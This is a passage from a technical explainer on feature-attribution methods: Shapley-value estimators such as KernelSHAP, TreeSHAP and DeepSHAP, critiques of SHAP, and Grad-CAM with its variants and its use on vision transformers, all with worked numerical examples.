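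The uniqueness theorem singles out one way of dividing credit once an analyst has fixed the value function v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the number of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one v to another, and its properties apply to v, not directly to the model. Under the conditional expectations in Lundberg and Lee's definition, for instance, a column that the model never reads can receive a score. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent units from one chosen reference input, and they prove a uniqueness result for it using axioms about the model itself.

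### Linear models

For a linear model with independent features, the order doesn't matter. Let f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and let the value function average over the absent features. Then

v(S) = b + Σ over j in S of wⱼxⱼ + Σ over j not in S of wⱼE[xⱼ],

where E[xⱼ] is the average of feature j. When feature i joins, the term wᵢE[xᵢ] becomes wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, and so the Shapley value is

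φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

The base value is v(∅) = b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ], the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee's corollary gives φ₀ = b instead, which breaks local accuracy unless the terms wⱼE[xⱼ] sum to zero. In the bank example, where b = 0, adding the applicant's scores of +2 and −9 to the correct base value of 5 gives the model's output of −2. Adding them to b would give −7. The derivation in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) implies the correct base value, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also measures contributions from the model's expected output.

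### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

For most other models, the exact sum takes too long to compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that computer scientists know of no fast exact method for all cases. The value function adds more computation. If v(S) averages over 100 background rows, evaluating each coalition takes 100 runs of the model.

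In permutation sampling, as described in Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the software starts from a reference input, adds the units one by one in a random order, and records each change in output. It then averages these changes over the sampled orders. One order takes M evaluations, plus one for the empty coalition, and gives every unit one marginal contribution. For the sickness score, each order gives a symptom either 5 or −3, so the standard error after n independently drawn orders is 4/√n, which is 0.4 for 100 orders and 0.2 for 400. Pairing one order with its reverse would give exactly 1 for both symptoms, because reversal cancels the error from any interaction between two units.

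KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate to perturbed copies, as LIME does, but with no penalty and with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weight of a copy z′ with |z′| units present is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, so their weight is infinite and the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. Matching the empty coalition sets φ₀ = v(∅), and matching the full one makes the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). In practice, the software imposes these two conditions directly and solves for the remaining coefficients.

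For the sickness score, the conditions are φ₀ = 0 and φ_fever + φ_cough = 2. The two remaining coalitions, with one symptom each, have equal weight, so the regression minimizes (5 − φ_fever)² + (5 − φ_cough)². The solution is 1 for each symptom, as before. The surrogate then predicts 1 for a patient with a single symptom, while the model's score is 5. KernelSHAP's scores can thus be the exact Shapley values even when the linear model fits the original poorly. LIME's R² would show the poor fit, but checking that the SHAP scores add up to the output would not reveal it.

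KernelSHAP also uses different copies from LIME. Its kernel is symmetric, so copies with almost everything hidden count as much as copies with almost everything visible. With 60 superpixels, about 22% of the total finite weight falls on copies with exactly one superpixel visible or one hidden, and the LIME library practically never draws such copies. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on a decision tree with ten features, repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size. They found that LIME's kernel reversed the direction of some effects.

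### Estimation error

When evaluating every coalition would take too much computation, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of them. It still imposes local accuracy, so the scores add up to the correct total even when individual scores are inaccurate. To check whether 1,000 coalitions were enough, a user has to repeat the run with another random seed or a larger sample. Sarpong and Commey note that the sampled estimates have bias as well as variance and that later researchers developed an unbiased version.

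The error depends on how strongly the units interact. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, shows that the estimate is exact for a purely additive value function once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine all the coefficients. When units interact, the estimate depends on which coalitions the software draws.

Newer estimators therefore try to model the interactions. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the most effective estimators fit a structured surrogate to the value function and return the surrogate's exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a linear surrogate, and PolySHAP extends it to polynomials. Both converge to the true values as the sample approaches all 2^M coalitions, but practical budgets are often orders of magnitude smaller. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines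 a learned function with a sampled correction for its errors. The estimates are unbiased, and the bound on their error shrinks as the learned function fits v better.

All this work brings estimates closer to the Shapley values of a given v. If the analyst defined v with the wrong reference, a more precise estimate doesn't correct that error.

### TreeSHAP

For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues replaced the exponential sum with a fast exact algorithm. To compute v(S), the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches the input. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training rows that went each way. In the first fever-and-cough tree above, the coalition with fever alone gives (0 + 80)/2 = 40.

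Repeating this for every coalition takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP instead sends all coalitions down each tree at once and records what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps coalitions of different sizes separate because their Shapley weights differ. This reduces the running time to the order of T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds, whereas a sum over coalitions would have had about 10³⁰ terms.

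*Linear TreeShap* (2022) reorganized the calculation with polynomial arithmetic. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) gives the resulting running time as L × D per tree, which is roughly ten times faster at depth 10 if constant factors are similar.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but it is exact only in averaging over coalitions. Its value function still depends on the tree's record of its training data. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them the method implicitly assumes that features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

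### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

Two faster estimators for neural networks use the network's internal computations. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the activations for the input with those for a reference. For each simple component of the network, it divides the change in the component's output by the change in its input. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as software computes a gradient. Captum's version repeats this for several references and averages the results.

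GradientSHAP adds random noise to the input, picks a random point on the straight line between a reference and the noisy input, and computes the gradient there. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, and averages the results over many draws. It assumes that the explanation model is linear between the input and the references. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for a linearized version of the network. According to Captum, both methods assume that the features are independent.

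A single artificial neuron that outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise shows the error this can cause. For the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the output is 2 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂ present and 1 with both. The exact Shapley values are (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 for x₂. DeepSHAP gives 2 and −1, because the neuron behaves linearly when the input is compared directly with the reference. GradientSHAP without the noise gives the same scores, because the gradient is (1, −1) all along the line from the reference to the input. These scores also add up to 1, but they don't reflect that x₂ has no effect when x₁ is absent.

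### Owen values for images

The partition explainer, the SHAP library's model-agnostic method for images, reduces the number of coalitions by arranging pixels in a hierarchy. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the explainer cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces towards single pixels. When it scores a region inside the left half, it treats the right half as either entirely visible or entirely hidden. It applies the same rule at every level and averages the results. Game theorists call scores from such group structures Owen values, although a contributor to SHAP's GitHub repository argues that "Winter value" is the correct name for a nested hierarchy.

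Owen values can differ greatly from ordinary Shapley values. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 when at least two of three patches are visible. If the hierarchy groups patches A and B together and leaves C on its own, the explainer tests C only when A and B are both hidden or both visible. C doesn't change the output in either case, so it gets 0, and A and B get 1/2 each. Ordinary Shapley values give all three patches 1/3. SHAP's documentation notes that the two kinds of score are the same for linear models.

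According to the documentation, exact computation with a balanced hierarchy takes a number of model evaluations quadratic in the number of units. Rashid and colleagues give the number as proportional to 4^d for a hierarchy of depth d. The two agree because a balanced hierarchy over n pixels has a depth of log₂ n, and 4 to that power is n². A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would still need about 2.5 billion evaluations, so the software limits how many it runs. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest total score and, when it reaches the limit, divides each remaining region's score evenly among its pixels. A region with strong positive and negative parts can have a total near zero and stay unsplit.

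Straight cuts also don't follow the outlines of objects. Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT instead builds the hierarchy from the bottom up by merging neighbouring areas with similar colours, then uses the same adaptive splitting. In their experiments, it usually located objects with fewer evaluations. For tables, SHAP's *Exact explainer* page suggests grouping columns with overlapping information about the label.

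| Estimator | What it assumes or requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Access to outputs | M evaluations per order, plus one for the empty coalition |
| KernelSHAP | Access to outputs | Chosen sample, up to 2^M coalitions |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and their training counts | T × L × D² |
| DeepSHAP | Independent features, linearized network | A forward and backward pass per reference |
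| GradientSHAP | Independent features, linearity between reference and input | A gradient per draw |
| Partition explainer | A hierarchy of units | M² evaluations if balanced, or a chosen budget |

### Do additive shares answer users' questions?

Kumar and colleagues argue that even exact Shapley values often fail to answer what people ask of an explanation, such as how to get a better result. In their example, a model computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² from a single feature that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Any change in x would lower that person's output, but the positive value might lead them to conclude that a higher x would raise it.

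A second example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless all features are present, so SHAP gives every feature the same share, whatever its value. For inputs of 100, 1 and 0.01, the product is 1 and each share is 1/3. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, because replacing any one factor with its average reduces the product to zero. But the equal shares don't show that adding 0.01 to the third input would double the output, while adding 0.01 to the first would hardly change it.

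The third problem is that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, while SHAP compares the prediction with the average output, which may not correspond to any real case. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle species whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If the baseline is the absence of all three causes, the Shapley values for a beetle with both mutations are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches the human preference, but the values don't show that one mutation would have been enough at the right temperature.

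SHAP's defenders have two partial replies. An analyst can replace the average with a more meaningful comparison, such as applicants whom the bank accepted. Kumar and colleagues discuss this option but point out that each score still averages over many hypothetical changes, so it does not predict the effect of any single one. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values recover some of the lost detail by splitting each score into a main effect and interactions with other features. For the sickness score, each symptom has a main effect of 5 and receives half of their interaction of −8. Each symptom's score of 1 is therefore 5 − 4, which shows that the symptoms partly cancel each other. The split would not help the person at x = 1, since a single feature has nothing to interact with.

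Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation, such as dividing a known gap between two outputs, but object to using them as a general measure of importance. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Can SHAP rank irrelevant features first?

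Huang and Marques-Silva began another line of criticism with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction and no smaller subset does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one, so sampling error does not explain the mismatch.

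Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. With all four inputs equally likely, the value function is:

| Features present | Average output |
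|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second, so its SHAP score is zero. Feature x₂ is irrelevant, but it raises the average by 1/2 if it joins first and leaves it unchanged if it joins second, so its score is 1/4.

SHAP correctly divides the gap of 1/4 between the output and the average among the features. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output when x₁ is unknown. Relevance, however, concerns which features are enough to guarantee this output. The SHAP scores would mislead a reader who wants to know what the prediction depends on, given everything else about the input.

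The problem extends beyond one contrived model. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. The proof doesn't show that such functions are common among trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) leaves their distribution as a question for further research. Some of the published examples also average class labels such as 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities. An analyst can avoid this by explaining a class score or a probability. The two-feature example doesn't have this weakness, because its output is a quantity and not a label.

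*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports a failure that looks similar. The SHAP library marked inputs as relevant even though their connections to the network's hidden layer had zero weight, so they could not change the output. If the value function fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, the exact Shapley values of these inputs are zero, and estimation error is the likely cause.

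Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failures they describe to the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) defines v(S) as 1 if fixing the features in S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this value function, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0 in the two-feature example. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops scores of this kind using both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

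The new scores reflect which features are relevant but no longer divide the gap between the output and the average, so a bank cannot use them to work out how many points an applicant's debts took off their score. For numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Computing the scores can also take a very long time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no measure that always gives irrelevant features zero can be fast for all of them. Huang and Marques-Silva expected their alternative to be efficient in some settings, such as decision trees.

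## Grad-CAM: weighting a network's feature maps by their gradients

Grad-CAM runs the network once, on the original image, and combines the feature maps of one convolutional layer with the gradient of a class score. LIME and KernelSHAP instead run a model many times on altered copies of the input.

### From the photograph to the heat map

The user runs the photograph through the network and stores the feature maps of one layer. Each map is one channel, the output of a single filter. In the formulas below, Aᵏ is the map of channel k and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its activation in row i and column j. The user then picks a class c, which need not be the predicted one, and takes its score yᶜ.

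A backward pass from yᶜ to the chosen layer gives a slope, ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, for every cell of every map. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per channel:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results and applies ReLU, the function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

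The result has one value per cell of the layer's grid. Software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colours.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight αₖᶜ as a partial linearization of the network after the chosen layer. Grad-CAM replaces all the layers between the feature maps and the class score with one number per channel.

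The Grad-CAM paper recommends using the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to parts of objects and its feature maps still have a spatial layout. In the image networks VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar heatmaps, with larger changes where the network reduces the size of its feature maps.

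### Why Grad-CAM reduces to CAM

Grad-CAM generalizes Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues that works only for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, global average pooling replaces each final feature map with its average, and a linear layer computes the class score from the averages. Leaving out the layer's constant, the class score is

yᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ,

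where wₖᶜ is the layer's weight for channel k and class c. Swapping the order of the sums gives

yᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏᵢⱼ ].

The expression in square brackets is CAM's value for one cell, so the class score is the average of the CAM map.

In the same network, a small increase in one activation raises the map's average by 1/Z of that increase, so the slope of the class score is wₖᶜ/Z in every cell. The Grad-CAM weight is the average of these identical slopes, so αₖᶜ = wₖᶜ/Z. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and the rescaling removes this factor. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two weights are equal, but they include the constant in the appendix.

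In this type of network, the gradients don't vary across a feature map, so averaging them loses nothing. Before ReLU, the heatmap's cells also add up to the class score, apart from the constant term. Other networks don't generally have either property.

### What each step discards

Suppose a channel raises the class score when it is active on the left of the image and lowers it by the same amount when it is active on the right. Its average gradient is zero, so the channel disappears from the heat map even though the network uses it. More generally, Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that multiplying a feature map by a single number either preserves its pattern of positive and negative values or reverses the whole pattern. It can't strengthen one corner and reverse the sign of another, even where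 multiplying by the gradient at each location would do both.

ReLU then removes the cells that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues expect these cells to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. They also propose a "counterfactual explanation", made by reversing the sign of every slope before averaging. This reverses the sign of the whole weighted sum, so the counterfactual map contains exactly the evidence that ReLU removed from the original, and the two maps together retain all of it.

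The gradients can be misleading when the class score is saturated, because a channel that matters can then have a gradient near zero. This can happen in VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps, but not in a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer, where the gradients at the final feature maps are the same for every photograph.

Explaining a probability adds the softmax saturation that Lerma and Lucas describe. When ResNet-18 labelled a photograph "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, Cai's Grad-CAM map of the probability missed the animal, although the map of the class score highlighted it. But the probability has an advantage when a picture contains several objects. Cai proves that, before ReLU, its map equals

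pᶜ × Σ pᵇ (Eᶜ − Eᵇ), summed over the other classes b,

where Eᶜ and Eᵇ are the maps of the class scores and pᶜ and pᵇ are the probabilities. The formula subtracts the maps of rival classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, ResNet-18's class-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, and the probability map did not. Cai's compromise, called ReST, explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the subtraction and still gives a usable gradient when the network is almost certain.

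Rescaling a Grad-CAM map removes the size of its values. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly changed a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly. They count this as robustness, but it also shows that a bright, well-placed heat map is not evidence that the network gives the class a high probability.

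### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the channels:

Lᶜᵢⱼ = ReLU( Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The HiResCAM paper proves that its method is faithful for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. In these networks, the class score is a constant plus the sum of each activation times its weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation, which here equals the weight. Its value for a cell before ReLU is therefore the sum of the terms that the cell adds to the score. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights in a channel with their average, which the network never uses to compute the score.

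For networks with global average pooling, such as standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, the weights within a channel are equal, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or for earlier layers of any network. Each cell in the last feature maps depends on a wide area of the photograph, and their proof does not show which pixels within that area mattered.

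To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled objects. For all 20 kinds, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the terms in the class score. HiResCAM's distance from those terms was zero, but this follows from the proof, so it is not independent evidence for the method.

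They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers, with five people judging each pair. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they picked Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. People thus tended to prefer the less accurate description of these networks. In examples from chest scans where a network had predicted lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might wrongly conclude that the network had looked at the wrong organ.

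### The localization results of 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM mainly on localization, the task of finding an object in a photograph with a network that has learned only from whole-image labels. For each predicted class, they kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the ImageNet validation photographs, the error rates were:

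| Method and network | Localization error, top prediction | Localization error, top five | Classification error, top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, VGG-16 modified for pooling | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM performed slightly better than CAM on the top prediction and worse on the top five predictions. It was more practical because it worked on the existing VGG-16, while CAM needed a modified and retrained network that classified less accurately.

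That difference in accuracy probably explains Grad-CAM's narrow win. In the ImageNet challenge, a box counts as correct only if the class is also correct. Going by these figures, Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62% of the photographs its network classified correctly, and CAM's for about 64%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested individual steps of Grad-CAM, using one crop of each photograph instead of ten. Removing ReLU raised the error on the top prediction from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing every gradient with its absolute value instead lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%, although this erases the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. They note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so confusing classes hardly raises a method's error on this test.

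Draelos and Carin go further and argue that overlap with an object should never count as a measure of correctness. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a correct explanation highlights the tracks and scores badly on overlap with the train. In their segmentation test, where the aim was to cover the whole object, Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM, averaging 31.8% overlap against 29.1% on the ResNet.

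A coarse map can still reveal a faulty model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

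### Other ways of weighting the maps

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep the feature maps and change the weights.

| Method | Weight for a feature map | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average slope | One forward and one backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | Average slope, with active cells counting more | The same |
| Grad-CAM++ | Combination of positive slopes, based on higher-order derivatives | The same |
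| LayerCAM | A separate weight per cell, equal to its slope if positive and zero otherwise | The same |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the map masks the photograph | One forward pass per channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the class score without the map | One forward pass per channel |

XGrad-CAM computes each channel's weight by summing gradient times activation over the channel's cells, then dividing by the sum of the activations. In a network with one fully connected layer, the cells of its map therefore add up to the same total as HiResCAM's before ReLU. Because each channel has only one weight, XGrad-CAM corrects the channel's total contribution but not the location of that contribution.

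Grad-CAM++ focuses on positive influences. Cai notes that it uses squares and cubes of the gradients to avoid computing higher-order derivatives, a shortcut that is valid only if the class score passes through an exponential function. Cai also argues that Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground, regardless of the class. The test case is the photograph of the cat and the dog, with "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the target class. ResNet-18 ranked this class as the least likely, so a good explanation should not highlight the animals.

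Score-CAM weights the feature maps without using gradients. It rescales each map into a mask, lays the mask over the photograph and runs the network on the result. A softmax over the resulting class scores gives the weight of each map. These weights are always positive, so no map can count against the class. Like LIME, Score-CAM measures how the network responds to partly hidden photographs, and it is similarly slow. Cai reports that Score-CAM takes more than 32 hours on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

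Guided Grad-CAM keeps the original weights and adds fine detail from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back to individual pixels, but passes it through each ReLU only where both the gradient and the activation are positive. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the resulting image by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

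Selvaraju and colleagues asked online workers which of two objects in a photograph a visualization showed. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing. However, Draelos and Carin cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Details such as stripes may therefore appear in the visualization because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network relied on them.

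The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of formula. Cai notes that a normalization step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolution and the pooling layer. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM produce identical maps when applied directly before pooling in ResNet-50, and all three score 78.6 out of 100 on ADCC. This measure combines how compact the map is, how consistent it is, and how well the highlighted region alone preserves the network's confidence. At the last convolution, Grad-CAM scores 78.5 and HiResCAM 78.7, but XGrad-CAM falls to 66.6.

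### Shapley values for channels and cells

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) replaces Grad-CAM's weights with Shapley values. The players are the channels, the output is the class score, and an absent channel has all its activations set to zero.

A layer with hundreds of channels has far too many orders to go through, so Jung and Oh developed an approximation called LIFT-CAM. It uses DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, to compute a contribution for every activation in one backward pass, then adds up the contributions within each channel. The approximation is exact if the network is linear after the chosen layer. VGG-16 is not, but it has few non-linear steps after its last convolution.

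Jung and Oh compared each method's weights with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders, using VGG-16 and 500 ImageNet photographs. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional.

| Method | Similarity to the channels' Shapley values |
|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 |
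| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 |

Ablation-CAM does almost as well as LIFT-CAM because its weights are the channels' leave-one-out effects, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM's figure is low partly because its weights measure something different from Shapley values. A Grad-CAM weight is the effect per unit of activation, whereas a Shapley value is a total contribution, which includes the amount of activation. In a linear network with pooling and two channels, with weights of 2 and 1 and average activations of 1 and 3, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, while Grad-CAM's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The cosine similarity is only 0.87, although both methods describe the network correctly.

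LIFT-CAM multiplies each feature map by a contribution that already includes the map's activation, so it counts the activation twice. Although the channel weights add up to the change in the class score, the cells of the final heat map do not.

Cai avoids the double counting by making the cells the players instead. A player is one position in the grid, together with the activations of all channels at that position. Near the actual activations, a linear function with the same slopes approximates the class score. In this approximation, adding cell (i, j) to any coalition changes the score by the same amount,

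Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ,

so this amount is also the cell's Shapley value. It is exactly HiResCAM's formula before ReLU, and Grad-CAM is the version with averaged slopes.

The result gives both methods a game-theoretic interpretation, but only for the linear approximation. Shapley values depend on coalitions in which most cells are zero, and slopes measured with every cell present may not describe those cases well. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, corrects for some of the curvature. It uses a second-order approximation to predict how much the slope changes from zero to the actual activations, then subtracts half of that change. For a quadratic function, this gives the slope at the halfway point. The correction needs one more backward pass and makes little difference in practice. When applied directly before pooling, it raised the ADCC score from 77.10 to 77.22 on ResNet-18 and from 78.64 to 78.77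 on ResNet-50.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It has no convolutional feature maps in its main layers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patch tokens. Many models add a class token, from which the last layer computes the class scores. In every block of layers, an operation called attention mixes information between the tokens.

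To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, software drops the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, treats each dimension of the token vectors as a channel, and applies the usual formulas. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that the grid is only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space this way. After several rounds of attention, a token may contain information from anywhere in the photograph, so a bright cell does not necessarily mean that the patch beneath it mattered.

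Wall and colleagues list six places within a transformer block from which researchers could take the "feature maps". Each choice gives the heat map a different mathematical meaning. A common choice is the normalized tokens before attention, which the software library pytorch-grad-cam also uses. Other options include the table of attention weights between tokens and the output of the block.

In a model that classifies from the class token alone, Grad-CAM fails on patch tokens taken after the last block's attention step. These tokens can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are all zero and the map is blank. A researcher has to take the tokens from before that step or from an earlier block.

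Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and most do not fully explain how they adapted the method. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) does specify its layer. It applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the normalized tokens before attention in the last block of the DINOv2 model.

Cai's experiments give a reason to be careful with that layer. They used Swin Transformers, which restrict attention to local windows and pool their tokens before classifying. At the layer directly before pooling, Grad-CAM scored 75.1 on ADCC for the smallest Swin model, against 45.4 for a baseline that weights the maps randomly. At the first normalization layer of the last block, only two of the methods beat the random baseline, and Grad-CAM was not one of them. Cai suggests that simple approximations cannot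 capture attention well and leaves the question to future research. Plain vision transformers are built differently, so the result may not apply to them.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best localization scores on most of the networks when the test was whether a map's peak fell inside a box around the object. A stricter test with exact outlines showed that most of this advantage came from how easy the box test is. The two methods located objects poorly on a network with a simplified, linear form of attention. On transformers with global attention, their maps were not very robust to small changes in the photograph, and Grad-CAM++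 failed completely on the original vision transformer.

Other methods use the attention weights directly. Attention rollout multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to estimate how information flows from the patches to the class token. Nishankar and colleagues found its maps stable but poor at locating objects, and they could compute it for only one of their seven transformers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) says rollout lacks a theoretical justification. It also describes Grad-SAM, which weights the attention tables with class gradients, as Grad-CAM does with feature maps.

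A newer method, BiCAM, shows evidence both for and against a class. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested it by deleting patches, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and comparing how quickly the prediction got worse. On ImageNet, the difference between the two was 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for AGCAM, the next best method, and 0.269 for attention rollout. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from ranking the least important patches better, while AGCAM was slightly better at identifying the most important ones.

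## What each method does with an absent feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so an analyst cannot leave a feature out. SHAP and LIME instead replace the feature, such as a patient's blood pressure or the left half of a photograph, with reference values and run the model again to estimate what it would return without that feature. Different reference values can produce different scores for the same model and input.

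### The choices behind a removal method

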